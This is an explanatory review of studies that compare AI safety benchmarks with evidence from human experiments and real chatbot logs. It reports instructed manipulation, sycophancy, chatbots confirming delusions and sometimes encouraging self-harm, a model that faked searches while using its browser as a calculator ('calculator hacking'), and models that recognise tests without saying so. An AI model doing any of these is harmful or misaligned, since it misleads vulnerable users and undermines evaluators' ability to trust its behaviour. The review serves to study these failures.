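Human participants, unlike simulated patients, have real beliefs and money, so researchers can observe whether a conversation with an AI changes what they think or do. Researchers have run such experiments on manipulation, human-like behaviour, flattering advice and help with biology. In each case, the models had also been scored in tests without human users, so the scores can be compared with what people did.

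### Manipulation in three domains

Akbulut and colleagues ran nine experiments, one for each combination of three domains (public policy, finance and health) and three countries (the United Kingdom, the United States and India). They tested Gemini 3 Pro with 10,101 participants recruited through crowd-working platforms.

Participants first gave an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100. In the policy experiments, they rated how strongly they supported a proposal, such as letting the police use live facial recognition. In the finance experiments, they divided an imaginary sum ($1,000 in the American version) between two fictional funds, one steady and one risky. In the health experiments, they chose between two fictional supplements, such as a sleep aid that worked quickly but left some people groggy and a slower one with fewer side effects.

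The researchers then randomly assigned participants to three groups. Two groups chatted for at least five turns with Gemini, which had hidden instructions to argue for one side. In the "explicit steering" group, the researchers also told it to use particular manipulative tactics. In the "non-explicit steering" group, they gave it only the goal and told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant. The control group read flip cards with short arguments that also favoured one side. The experiments therefore compare a one-sided conversation with one-sided reading, and can't show what people would have done with balanced information or none.

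Afterwards, participants gave their opinion again and had two chances to act on it. In the policy experiments, they could sign a petition and give some or all of a bonus ($3 in the United States) to a campaign group, which was also fictitious. In finance, they could ask to see an adviser and invest a small extra bonus in the strategy they had chosen. In health, they could ask to see an adviser and give up part of their bonus for a trial of the supplement.

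People who began on the opposite side counted as having "flipped" if they crossed the midpoint. Those who began neutral or in agreement counted as having "strengthened" their belief if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the end of the scale. The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts of participants.

| Outcome | Flip cards | Non-explicit steering | Explicit steering | Odds ratio, explicit steering against cards (95% interval) |
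|---|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: belief strengthened | 47% | 55% | 56% | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) |
| Policy: belief flipped | 31% | 46% | 49% | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) |
| Policy: signed petition | 34% | 39% | 40% | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) |
| Policy: donated | 12% | 15% | 15% | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) |
| Finance: belief strengthened | 17% | 42% | 49% | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) |
| Finance: belief flipped | 35% | 62% | 65% | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) |
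| Finance: asked for adviser | 17% | 19% | 20% | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) |
| Finance: invested bonus | 52% | 60% | 62% | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) |
| Health: belief strengthened | 58% | 50% | 59% | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) |
| Health: belief flipped | 46% | 41% | 55% | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) |
| Health: asked for adviser | 20% | 21% | 21% | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) |
| Health: paid for trial | 10% | 10% | 11% | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) |

An odds ratio divides the odds of an outcome in one group by the odds in another. When the outcome is common, the odds ratio looks larger than the change in the percentages. In finance, the share of people who flipped rose from 35% to 65%, which is less than double, but the odds ratio is 3.44.

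The conversations changed opinions more than actions. In finance, the share of people who reversed their opinion was 30 percentage points higher with the explicitly steered model than with the cards, but the share who invested their bonus was only 10 points higher. The donation rate rose by about 2.5 points, which was not statistically significant but could still be a real effect. With about 1,200 people in each group and a donation rate of 12%, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting a rise of about four points, and a lower chance of detecting a smaller one.

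Akbulut and colleagues describe manipulation as most effective in finance and least effective in health, but this ranking depends heavily on how well the flip cards did in each domain. In health, 59% of eligible participants strengthened their belief with explicit steering, compared with 58% with the cards alone. In finance, the figures were 49% and 17%. The researchers acknowledge the problem and suggest that the health cards were more convincing because they looked like reviews from other users. The model may also have performed worse in health. Participants found it more repetitive and less knowledgeable there, possibly because of its safety training, and the non-explicitly steered version strengthened fewer beliefs than the cards did.

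The evidence on differences between countries is weaker. The paper gives no effect sizes by country. The researchers pooled all three groups, including the people who saw only flip cards, and tested whether each outcome was equally common in each country. Participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK or the US in 22 of 24 comparisons, while British and American participants differed from each other in five of 12. For instance, Indian participants in the policy and health experiments were more likely to act but less likely to strengthen their beliefs. The researchers conclude that findings about AI manipulation may not carry over from one region to another. That may well be true, but these tests would give the same result if Indian participants simply signed more petitions whatever they had read. To show that the AI's influence differs, the researchers would have to measure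 the difference in outcomes between people who used the AI and people who saw the cards, and compare that difference across countries.

### Manipulative cues and changed minds

The researchers also measured how often manipulative cues appeared in the model's replies, evidence of a kind that a developer could collect without recruiting anyone. An LLM judge checked the policy conversations for eight cues: appeals to fear, appeals to guilt, maligning a group of people, casting doubt on the person's surroundings (such as the news media), casting doubt on the person's own perception, false promises, social pressure and false urgency. It found at least one cue in 30.3% of replies with explicit steering and 8.8% of replies with non-explicit steering.

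In the policy experiments, the first version flipped 49% of opponents, compared with 46% for the other version, and none of the four outcomes differed significantly between them. This agrees with the paper's conclusion that the frequency of manipulation does not consistently predict its success. A developer who had only the cue counts would conclude that the first version was more than three times as manipulative and would probably expect it to change more minds.

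However, the manipulative tactics may still have helped. Before rounding, explicit steering did better than non-explicit steering on all 12 outcomes in the table, and significantly better on three: strengthened beliefs in finance, and both belief measures in health. The 95% interval for the difference in flipped policy beliefs runs from roughly −3 to +10 points, so a moderate advantage is possible there too. Most of the persuasion seems to have come from what the two versions shared, a model arguing persistently for one side, and the extra tactics seem to have added a little.

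People were less likely to change their beliefs or act as the model wanted in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to change their beliefs when it maligned a group or cast doubt on their surroundings. These correlations are exploratory, and some could be due to chance because the researchers did not correct for the number of tests. The model also chose when to use each of these cues. If it appealed to guilt mainly when a person was already resisting, appeals to guilt would be associated with failure even if they helped slightly. Researchers would need to assign cues at random to measure their effects.

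Errors in the cue count could also hide a relationship. The LLM judge was 95% accurate on clear examples but only 57% accurate on a harder set of borderline replies, where people decided whether each one contained a cue. On a sample of these replies, experts hardly agreed with the judge (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.15, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect), and laypeople agreed with it no more than expected by chance. A noisy count correlates less with any outcome than an accurate one. The comparison between the two steering conditions is more informative because it depends on which instructions the model received, not on the judge's labels.

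The rate of replies with manipulative cues was more than twice as high with simulated users as with real people. When language models played people of high or low expertise and resistance, the rate was 64.5% under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering. Explicit steering also produced the higher rate with real people. Akbulut and colleagues think the higher rates in simulation probably reflect differences between real and simulated users, but they note that they could instruct the model being tested to behave more adversarially when no person would see its replies. If they did, part of the increase came from those instructions.

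### Human-like behaviour and people's impressions

A simulated-user test agreed better with people in a study of anthropomorphism, the tendency to see human qualities in non-human things. *Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) defined 14 behaviours that might encourage it, including claims to have feelings, a body or a personal history, expressions of empathy, and the use of "I". Gemini 1.5 Pro played users who wanted friendship, life coaching, career advice or help with planning, and held 960 five-turn conversations with each of four models. Three LLM judges labelled the 19,200 replies for every behaviour except first-person pronouns, which the researchers counted directly. For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of the conversations that contained the behaviour first showed it after the opening reply.

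To test whether the scores matched what people noticed, the researchers instructed Gemini 1.5 Pro to behave in either a very or a minimally human-like way. The simulated-user test gave the two versions clearly different scores. Then 1,101 people each talked with one version for 10 to 20 minutes, answered a questionnaire about how human-like it seemed, and described it in a short paragraph.

People's ratings agreed with the test, averaging 4.0 on a five-point scale for the human-like version and 3.25 for the other. A randomly chosen person who had talked with the human-like version would give a higher rating than a randomly chosen person from the other group about 71% of the time (counting ties as half). The written descriptions gave much weaker support. The researchers used a language model to estimate how readily each description would fit a human pronoun such as "she" instead of "it". On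 this measure, the same comparison favoured the human-like version only about 52% of the time, barely more than chance, though the difference was statistically significant.

The study provides evidence of predictive validity, but for a very easy comparison, because the researchers deliberately made the two versions very different. The four ordinary models scored similarly on their test, and the experiment did not show whether people would notice such small differences. Ibrahim and colleagues also measured people's impressions of the chatbot rather than harm to them. Some people may confide too much in a chatbot that seems human, while others may just enjoy the conversation.

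The difference from the manipulation experiments probably has to do with how directly the model's words produce the outcome. When a chatbot talks about its childhood, those words do much to make it seem human. An appeal to fear works only if a person believes it, gives it more weight than their existing views and then acts. Counts of a model's behaviours should therefore predict people's immediate impressions better than their decisions.

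### Flattering advice

People's reactions to sycophantic advice provide evidence of a problem that a safety score could easily miss. A reply such as "you did what was right for you" contains nothing dangerous, so most static harm benchmarks would presumably count it as safe. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) first measured how often 11 models endorsed what users had done. The test included 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. The community had judged against the writer in all of these posts, but the models sided with the writer in 51% of them on average.

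The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 Americans. A first version of the paper with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) had reported two of these. In two of the experiments, participants imagined being in a conflict taken from the forum and read a reply that either supported or criticised their behaviour. In the third, they recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it for eight turns with a chatbot designed to be either sycophantic or critical. The sycophantic chatbot was realistic in that it endorsed users about as often as leading commercial models did. All participants then rated, from 1 to 7, how far they were in the right and how willing they were to repair the relationship, for example by apologising.

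| Experiment | Participants | Sycophancy's effect on feeling in the right | Sycophancy's effect on willingness to repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, friendly or machine-like style | 804 | +2.04 | −1.45 |
| Imagined conflict, reply labelled as AI or human | 801 | +1.53 | −1.03 |
| Own conflict, live chat | 800 | +1.04 | −0.49 |

Sycophancy changed people's judgements in all three experiments, whether or not they believed an AI had written the reply. The letters participants wrote to the other person in the conflict give some evidence beyond ratings. After critical replies, 75% of the letters contained an apology or an admission of fault, compared with 50% after sycophantic ones.

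The effects were smaller when people discussed their own conflicts. Participants who imagine themselves in someone else's conflict are also simulating a user, and they may change their minds about it more easily than about a conflict of their own. The third experiment also differed in other ways: it used a conversation instead of a single reply, and each person brought a different conflict. Still, a developer who relied on the first experiment would have overestimated the live chat's effect on willingness to repair by a factor of three.

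User satisfaction would have been a worse guide to harm than a count of endorsements. Participants rated the sycophantic replies higher in quality, and in the live chat they trusted the sycophantic model more and were more willing to use it again. A company that picked the chatbot users liked more would therefore pick the one that made them less willing to apologise.

None of the experiments had a neutral condition because, Cheng and colleagues explain, people often took neutral replies as approval. Without one, the differences combine the effects of flattery and criticism, and the harm from flattery alone could be smaller. The right answer is also harder to determine in the live chat. The forum's users had judged the imagined conflicts, but nobody outside the conversation had judged the real ones, and some participants may have had no reason to apologise.

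### Biology novices with and without AI

In biology, a benchmark score would have suggested more danger than researchers later observed. The AI evaluator METR (2026) reports that in early 2025 OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. If novices could easily use that knowledge, AI would make dangerous work possible for many more people. Two trials published in February 2026 tested how much of it novices could use, one on paper and the other in a laboratory.

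In the paper-based trial, reported in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) asked people with little biology experience to answer questions from eight benchmarks, with up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Ten people without a scientific or technical background each answered many questions, alternating between having AI and having only the internet. Another 47 people, who had technical backgrounds, usually did one computing task each under one of the two conditions. The available models included o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4.

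AI raised the novices' accuracy from about 5% to about 17%. The paper describes this as "4.16× more accurate", but 4.16 is an odds ratio, and accuracy a little more than tripled. On a virology benchmark, novices with AI scored 28%, compared with 5% for novices without it and 22% for experts who used only the internet.

The models alone often did better than the novices using them. On one molecular biology benchmark, a model alone scored 49% and novices with AI scored 25%. So even on the benchmark's own questions, the model's score overstated what a person would achieve with it. There were exceptions, including a set of very difficult short questions on which people with AI beat the best model. The small number of participants makes it hard to say how typical these novices were.

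In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report the laboratory trial they ran at the research organisation Active Site. They randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and AI. Participants worked without human guidance for eight weeks, in up to 39 four-hour sessions, on five tasks that together modelled a workflow relevant to biosecurity. Assessors did not know which group a participant belonged to. The main outcome was completion of the three core tasks.

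Four of the 77 people in the AI group succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 in the internet group, who worked without AI (6.6%). Before the results were known, experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of prediction) had expected 27% of the AI group and 12% of the internet group to succeed.

This result is weaker evidence of safety than it may appear. So few people finished that the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The AI group also did better on some secondary measures. A larger share of its members completed the step in 21 of 22 intermediate steps, and on one of the core tasks 69% succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet group (p = 0.059). When Hong and colleagues combined all five tasks in an unplanned analysis, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The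 trial is therefore evidence against a very large effect but not against a moderate one.

The two trials used several of the same models, so a difference in model generation is unlikely to explain why AI helped so much more on paper. Benchmark questions come from experts, who know what information matters, whereas a novice has to work out what to ask and then recognise a bad answer. Hong and colleagues analysed the effect of heavier AI use on only one task, and found that people who used AI more did not do better. Participants with and without AI both named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Over time, those with AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

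Another explanation is that the models often gave incorrect advice. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* that SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, and the research institute RAND found this when they reanalysed the trial's transcripts. A lack of practical skill was therefore not the only obstacle. A model can do very well on an expert's question and still mislead a novice who describes a problem badly.

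The reanalysis also suggests that the trial's results may not apply to current models. Participants had access to models from mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4, and got GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 only in the final weeks. Rodriguez and colleagues report that newer models gave considerably more accurate advice by 2026. OpenAI has since released several generations of more capable models, and Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes tests of GPT-6.2 Astra that include a simulated laboratory workflow. If wrong advice was a major obstacle in 2025, a repeat of the trial could have a different result. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue separately, in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, that novices' inexperience should not reassure anyone, because the simplest routes to misuse require only basic skills.

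The trial was still useful to people estimating the risk. The Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* reports that forecasts of biological risk converged considerably after forecasters saw the trial's results and each other's answers. But such a trial is too slow to replace benchmarks, because a developer has to decide about each new model before releasing it. Participants finished in August 2025, and the paper appeared six months later. It is more practical to make benchmarks resemble the work more closely. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a test based on raw experimental data, because questions built from published figures may miss the ambiguity of routine work.

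### How close the experiments come to harm

These experiments measure how people react, which benchmarks don't, but the researchers controlled most of what came before the reaction. Gemini 3 Pro tried to persuade people because the researchers instructed it to. When they told it just to help simulated users reach a decision, only 1.9% of its replies contained manipulative cues. The experiments therefore estimate how a persuasive model affects people, but provide little evidence of how often people encounter one. The live chat about personal conflicts is closer to ordinary use because its sycophantic chatbot matched commercial models, but the researchers still chose the kinds of conflict.

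Ethical limits also keep the stakes low. Cheng and colleagues chose relatively minor conflicts to avoid distressing participants. In the manipulation experiments, participants could give up at most a small bonus, and the researchers told them afterwards what was fictitious. The researchers kept the option of more adversarial instructions for simulated users only. As a result, the evidence from people is strongest for mild influence and scarcest for the severe harms that worry developers most. We can't assume that severe harms follow the same pattern. Someone who easily changes their mind about a fictitious supplement might refuse to stop taking a prescribed medicine, and someone in a mental-health crisis might be far easier to influence than a paid volunteer.

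The volunteers also differ from the people at risk in other ways. Crowd workers know they are in a study and may guess what the researchers expect. Cheng and colleagues found that personal traits made little difference to the effect of sycophancy and suggest that almost anyone could be susceptible. Their sample supports this for ordinary American adults with ordinary conflicts, but it can't rule out stronger reactions in people with delusions or severe depression. In the biology trial, most participants were undergraduates from around Boston who were paid by the hour and had agreed not to study the subject outside the sessions. A determined attacker would not accept that restriction and might also choose more experienced collaborators.

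Apart from the biology trial, exposure was brief, and researchers asked about beliefs and intentions soon after the conversation. The experiments may therefore overstate or understate the effect by an unknown amount. A 20-point shift in opinion may reverse by the next morning, and eight turns would show only a small part of the effect of talking to a flattering chatbot every evening for a year.

Finally, a changed belief or action is not always an outcome harm, and the measures that Akbulut and colleagues used often can't show whether the change was bad for the person. A participant who changes their mind about facial recognition may have heard a good argument. For this reason the researchers call their measure "persuasive" efficacy, although the study is about manipulation. The clearest example is the financial experiment, in which American and British participants could keep an extra dollar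 or pound, or invest it knowing that it would double, keep its value or fall by half. If those three results were equally likely, each dollar or pound invested would become 1.17 on average, so participants who invested because the AI encouraged them would have made a sensible choice.

Experiments on people are therefore also a proxy for harm, though a closer one than simulations. They could measure harm more directly without putting anyone in danger. For instance, the flattery experiments measured whether people intended to apologise. Researchers could contact the same people a month later and ask whether they had apologised and whether they were on speaking terms with the other person.

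## Evidence from real conversations and reported cases

In the experiments on people, researchers chose the topics and usually told the chatbot how to behave. Records of ordinary use show what people ask when nobody has set them a task, how long they keep talking and how often a chatbot gives bad replies. They can also reveal failures evaluators did not think to test for. Of the 210 safety benchmarks Yu and colleagues reviewed, 81% covered only risks their designers had defined in advance.

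Most records of real conversations belong to AI companies. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that in a given week 0.07% of ChatGPT users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.15% have conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent, and 0.15% seem to have a heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users at the time, so Platformer put the number showing possible signs of psychosis or mania at 560,000.

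These figures suggest how many people in distress use ChatGPT, but not whether it made any of them worse. They are also very sensitive to classification errors. OpenAI acknowledges that it has to accept some false alarms to find a useful share of such rare conversations. If the true rate of psychosis or mania were 0.02%, a classifier that found 90% of those users but wrongly flagged 0.05% of everyone else would report about 0.07%, more than three times the true rate.

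### Distorted beliefs and regretted actions

Anthropic has published a more detailed analysis of its own traffic, *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), which covers 1.5 million Claude conversations from one week in December 2025. The researchers looked for "disempowerment potential", the risk that a conversation leads someone to hold false beliefs, make value judgements that are not really their own, or act against their values. One Claude model screened out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and another rated the rest from "none" to "severe". To protect privacy, the researchers worked mainly from the resulting rates and machine-written summaries of similar conversations.

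Severe potential for distorted beliefs, such as Claude confirming a delusion, appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential for some kind of harm, compared with less than 1% of those about software, which made up around 40% of use. In the conversations with distorted beliefs, Claude most often agreed too readily with what the user already thought, especially about another person's thoughts or feelings, and seldom invented falsehoods.

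Sharma and colleagues also looked for signs that harm had followed. In 0.048% of conversations, users appeared to have adopted a distorted belief, and some had ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators because of it. In another 0.018%, users had acted on Claude's advice in ways that seemed to conflict with their values. Some had sent messages Claude drafted, then returned to say they regretted it.

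The researchers think these rates are probably a lower bound, because people can regret something without telling the chatbot. But wrongly flagged conversations would push the rates up, and some of these users might have ended the relationship anyway. More than 95% of the classifier's ratings were within one level of a person's rating, but this is weaker evidence of accuracy than it sounds, because the scale has only four levels. A program that always answered "mild" would be within one level of every rating except "severe".

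User ratings would not have revealed the problem. Conversations with moderate or severe potential received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than average, and so did those in which users seemed to have adopted a distorted belief. Only conversations with signs of regret were rated below average. The higher ratings are consistent with the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, in which participants preferred the flattering chatbot. They also support the argument in *Deployment-Relevant Alignment Cannot Be Inferred from Model-Level Evaluation Alone* (2026) that clicks and retention measure whether a product serves the company's goals, which may differ from the user's.

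### Chat logs from people who report harm

A random sample of traffic contains few severe cases, and the researchers cannot follow those users over time. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (Moore, Anthis and colleagues, 2026) instead examines logs from 19 people who had suffered psychological harm that they or their families connected with a chatbot. One of the 19 had died by suicide. Many of the logs were obtained through a support group. They contained 391,562 messages in 4,761 conversations, mostly with GPT-4o.

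The researchers read samples of the logs, developed 28 codes for what users and chatbots did, and had a Gemini model apply them to every message. More than 70% of the chatbots' messages were sycophantic. In 37.5%, the chatbot attributed grand significance to the user or their ideas, and in 21.2% it presented itself as sentient. When users expressed suicidal thoughts, the chatbot discouraged self-harm or suggested help in 56.4% of cases and encouraged or facilitated self-harm in 9.9%. It encouraged violent thoughts in 17% or 33% of cases (the paper gives both figures).

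Two researchers checked every message that Gemini had flagged for suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of 81 for suicide but only 82 of 133 for violence. Most of the other codes had no such check. In a sample of 560 messages, Gemini agreed with the majority of human raters 78% of the time. The percentages for crisis replies are therefore better supported than most, but they come from few messages, written by at most 19 people.

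The logs cannot show which behaviours led to harm because there is no comparison group. Moore and colleagues excluded logs with no sign of delusions and did not collect any from similar users who were not harmed. Flattery may have been just as common in ordinary conversations with GPT-4o. The same problem affects their finding that conversations continued for more than twice as long after a message expressing romantic interest. Affectionate messages from the chatbot may have kept people talking, or people who were already absorbed may have been more likely to express affection.

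### How the logs differ from the tests

The median conversation in these logs was 14 messages long, shorter than many simulated ones. SIM-VAIL, the test with 30 simulated vulnerable users, allowed up to ten turns, or 20 messages. But a few very long conversations raised the average in the logs to 82 messages, and some people exchanged tens of thousands of messages over several months. *When Chatbots Accommodate* (2026) uses transcripts donated by users of companion chatbots, and those from the app Replika averaged 564 turns. Donors choose what to share, so this average may not be typical of Replika users.

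Longer test conversations would capture only part of this history if each one still started afresh, because users can carry material from one conversation to the next. One person in the study by Moore and colleagues asked the chatbot for a message that would preserve its personality, then pasted it into several later conversations and kept refining it. The chatbot eventually said that the user had built a "symbolic consciousness scaffolding".

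The failures in the logs also differ from those in most static benchmarks, which concentrate on requests for dangerous or offensive content. In the Claude conversations, the model labelled users' partners "narcissistic", confirmed that ordinary events were part of a plot, and scripted dozens of romantic messages word for word. Simulated-user tests come closer to these failures, since SIM-VAIL covers false beliefs and dependence, and Ibrahim and colleagues count a model's claims to have feelings. Neither test has an obvious counterpart to the scripted messages.

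Risky conversations are far more common in simulated tests than in real use. In SIM-VAIL, 64% of conversations contained a seriously concerning reply that was followed by another turn, while 0.076% of real Claude conversations had severe potential for distorted beliefs. The definitions and models differ, and SIM-VAIL was adversarial by design.

### Why a test score is not a rate in use

OpenAI also builds its safety tests from difficult cases, and its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* warns that their error rates do not represent average traffic. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) quantify the difference in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. The table compares GPT-5.4's replies to provocative prompts, which had led earlier models to misbehave, with its replies in ordinary ChatGPT use.

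| Category | Unsafe replies to provocative prompts | Unsafe replies per 100,000 turns in use | Test rate divided by rate in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment | 21.0% | 63.4 | 331 |
| Violence | 16.9% | 13.7 | 1,234 |
| Sexual content | 6.7% | 110.2 | 61 |
| Hate | 5.7% | 39.0 | 146 |
| Self-harm | 1.3% | 3.7 | 351 |
| Non-violent wrongdoing | 0.0% | 11.4 | 0 |

A reader who took the 21% for harassment as a rate in use would expect 21,000 unsafe replies per 100,000 turns, 331 times the actual number. The rate in use is

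q × (failure rate on provocative prompts) + (1 − q) × (failure rate on all other prompts),

where q is the share of real prompts that are as provocative as those in the test. Even if the model never failed on other prompts, q could be at most 0.0634% / 21% = 0.3%.

The ratio of the failure rate on the test to the rate in real use varies from 61 for sexual content to 1,234 for violence, so dividing every test score by the same number would not make the scores accurate. The test also ranks these two categories in the wrong order. GPT-5.4 failed more than twice as often on violence prompts as on sexual content prompts, but in use it produced eight times as many unsafe replies with sexual content as with violence.

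A score of zero can mislead in the same way, as the last row shows. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates how much a clean result should change an evaluator's mind. Suppose a model fails on either one prompt in 1,000 or one in 2,000, and the evaluator considers both equally likely. After 520 prompts (the size of AdvBench, a common benchmark) without a failure, the probability of the lower rate rises only from 50% to 56%. If the two possible rates were one in 100 and one in 200, it would rise to 93%. A clean test is therefore much weaker evidence about rare failures than about common ones, even when its prompts match real use.

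### Checking forecasts after release

Test scores that misstate how often failures occur might still predict which failures will become more or less common. OpenAI's October 2025 announcement allows a rough check because it gives figures for how much an update to GPT-5 improved results both on tests and in real traffic.

| Area | Undesired replies in tests, before and after | Reduction in tests | Estimated reduction in real traffic |
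|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis and mania | 73% to 8% | 89% | 65% |
| Self-harm and suicide | 23% to 9% | 61% | 65% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% to 3% | 94% | about 80% |

The tests correctly showed an improvement in all three areas but overstated it in two. Three comparisons are too few to show how well such tests predict results in real traffic, and OpenAI judged both the tests and the traffic by its own definitions of a good reply.

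Williams and colleagues, also at OpenAI, carried out a much larger check, analysing about 1.3 million conversations in total. They took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, removed everything after one of the user's messages, and had a new model write the next reply. A GPT-5 model then graded the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour. After the new model's release, they applied the same grading to real traffic.

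They compared this replay method with the provocative prompts for nine categories of prohibited content across three releases. In 13 cases the actual rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5. Replay correctly predicted the direction of 12 of these changes, and the provocative prompts predicted seven, about as many as guessing would. Three of the prompts' six errors concerned extremism, where every model had scored 0%, so the test could not detect any change. The prompts were right in seven of the other ten cases, so they seem to contain some information about trends, at least where models still fail some of them.

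Replay was less successful at predicting exact rates. On average, its forecasts for GPT-5.4 were no better than assuming the previous model's rates would not change, though they were better for most categories whose rates changed substantially. The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched for something. Replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 turns, but the actual rate was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute this error to differences between their replay software and the live product, which they say they have since addressed.

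The forecasts were too low for two categories close to what the mental-health tests measure. Replies that reinforced delusional, manic or paranoid beliefs occurred 5.2 times per 100,000 turns, compared with a forecast of 3.1. Replies that encouraged unhealthy dependence occurred 32.1 times per 100,000 turns, compared with a forecast of 10.6.

Calculator hacking also shows how real traffic can reveal a failure that nobody had listed. It first appeared in GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues established only afterwards that an automated search of replayed conversations would have found it before release, and it is their only example. They acknowledge that a catastrophic failure that happens once in ten million conversations would probably not appear in a replay of one million.

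Outside researchers have to use public data instead. Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, the public collection in which Huang studied pushback, to predict which of two models would misbehave more, and they were right in 64% of comparisons. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. WildChat is old and contains an unusually large share of heavy users, according to *AI Fiction in the Wild* (2026). *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026) uses only the logs from before September 2024 because the later ones have irregular spikes in activity. For better data, outsiders depend on the companies, whose staff often help write the studies. For example, *Beyond Simulations* (2026) examines 20,000 real conversations with a mental-health chatbot, and four of its authors work for the chatbot's maker.

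Such checks are rare, and they compare labels before release with labels after release. A grader that misses a subtle kind of manipulation will miss it both times, so the forecast will look accurate. Replay also stops after one new reply, so it cannot show how the user would have responded. No published study appears to test whether benchmark or simulated-user scores predict how many people are later harmed. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) concludes that benchmark performance alone does not reliably predict behaviour in the real world. It cites a medical study in which models with strong benchmark results still gave some unsafe or ambiguous replies across more than 300,000 real interactions. A good score therefore does not rule out failures, but a model with a worse score might have failed more often.

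### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Williams and colleagues gave GPT-5.2 transcripts of its own work and asked whether each came from an evaluation or from real use. It labelled as evaluations at least 98.9% of transcripts from every group of traditional tests and 5.4% of real conversations. It usually relied on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions. In 1.2% to 26.8% of alignment tests, the model reasoned without prompting that it was being tested, compared with 0.018% of real conversations. Replayed conversations were much closer to real use, within a factor of 2.6 on every measure.

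Evaluators cannot rely on models to say when they suspect they are being tested. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reports tests by the UK AI Security Institute in which Claude Opus 4.6 recognised an evaluation 45.5% of the time when asked afterwards, but mentioned being tested without prompting in only 2.3% of cases. The figures for Opus 4.5 were 12.5% and 11.0%. *The Evaluation Differential* (2026) cites measurements of a model's internal activity that were consistent with it recognising a test in about 26% of problems from a coding benchmark, 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding and under 1% of real Claude conversations.

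It is less clear how much recognising a test changes a model's behaviour. In one experiment that *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* describes, adding or removing a model's reasoning about being tested changed how often it acted covertly. In another, doing so had at most a small effect on the answers of open-weight models. The tests that GPT-5.2 recognised easily involved coding, mathematics and scheming, so the figures may not apply to simulated patients. But a simulated patient who writes in unusually tidy sentences could reveal that the conversation is a test, and a model that became more careful as a result would look safer than it is.

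### Lawsuits, press reports and incident databases

The most severe harms usually become public through courts and journalists. Moore and colleagues mention seven lawsuits filed against OpenAI in November 2025, whose allegations included dependence, delusions and suicide. *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations* (2026) describes two reported suicides of people who had used companion chatbots intensively for weeks or months. Such cases can establish that a chatbot encouraged someone who later died. They also give evaluators good reason to test for that behaviour, as Archiwaranguprok and colleagues did with their 18 reported cases. They are weaker evidence that the chatbot caused the death, because a lawsuit contains one side's allegations and the person may already have been at risk.

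They also cannot show how often such harm occurs. In *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026), OpenAI says that more than 900 million people use ChatGPT each week. If one in 10,000 of them would have a first psychotic episode in a given year whether or not they used a chatbot, that would be 90,000 people, many of whom would have discussed their beliefs with ChatGPT before they became ill. Journalists could find hundreds of distressing transcripts even if ChatGPT had made nobody worse. And a chatbot that caused thousands of additional cases might attract little attention, because most patients never speak to a reporter or a lawyer.

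Databases of AI incidents have the same weakness. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) reports that the AI Incident Database held 1,460 incidents and the OECD's monitor 9,218. News coverage is a major source for both, and the OECD's monitor may count one event several times when articles about it appear months apart. Companies have more complete reports about their own products, but *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025) notes that outsiders cannot analyse reports that companies keep internal. More reporting would help investigators understand how failures happen, but it might not produce a reliable rate. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026) points out that NASA has long collected voluntary reports of aviation incidents and still warns that they cannot be used to estimate total frequency or a stable trend.

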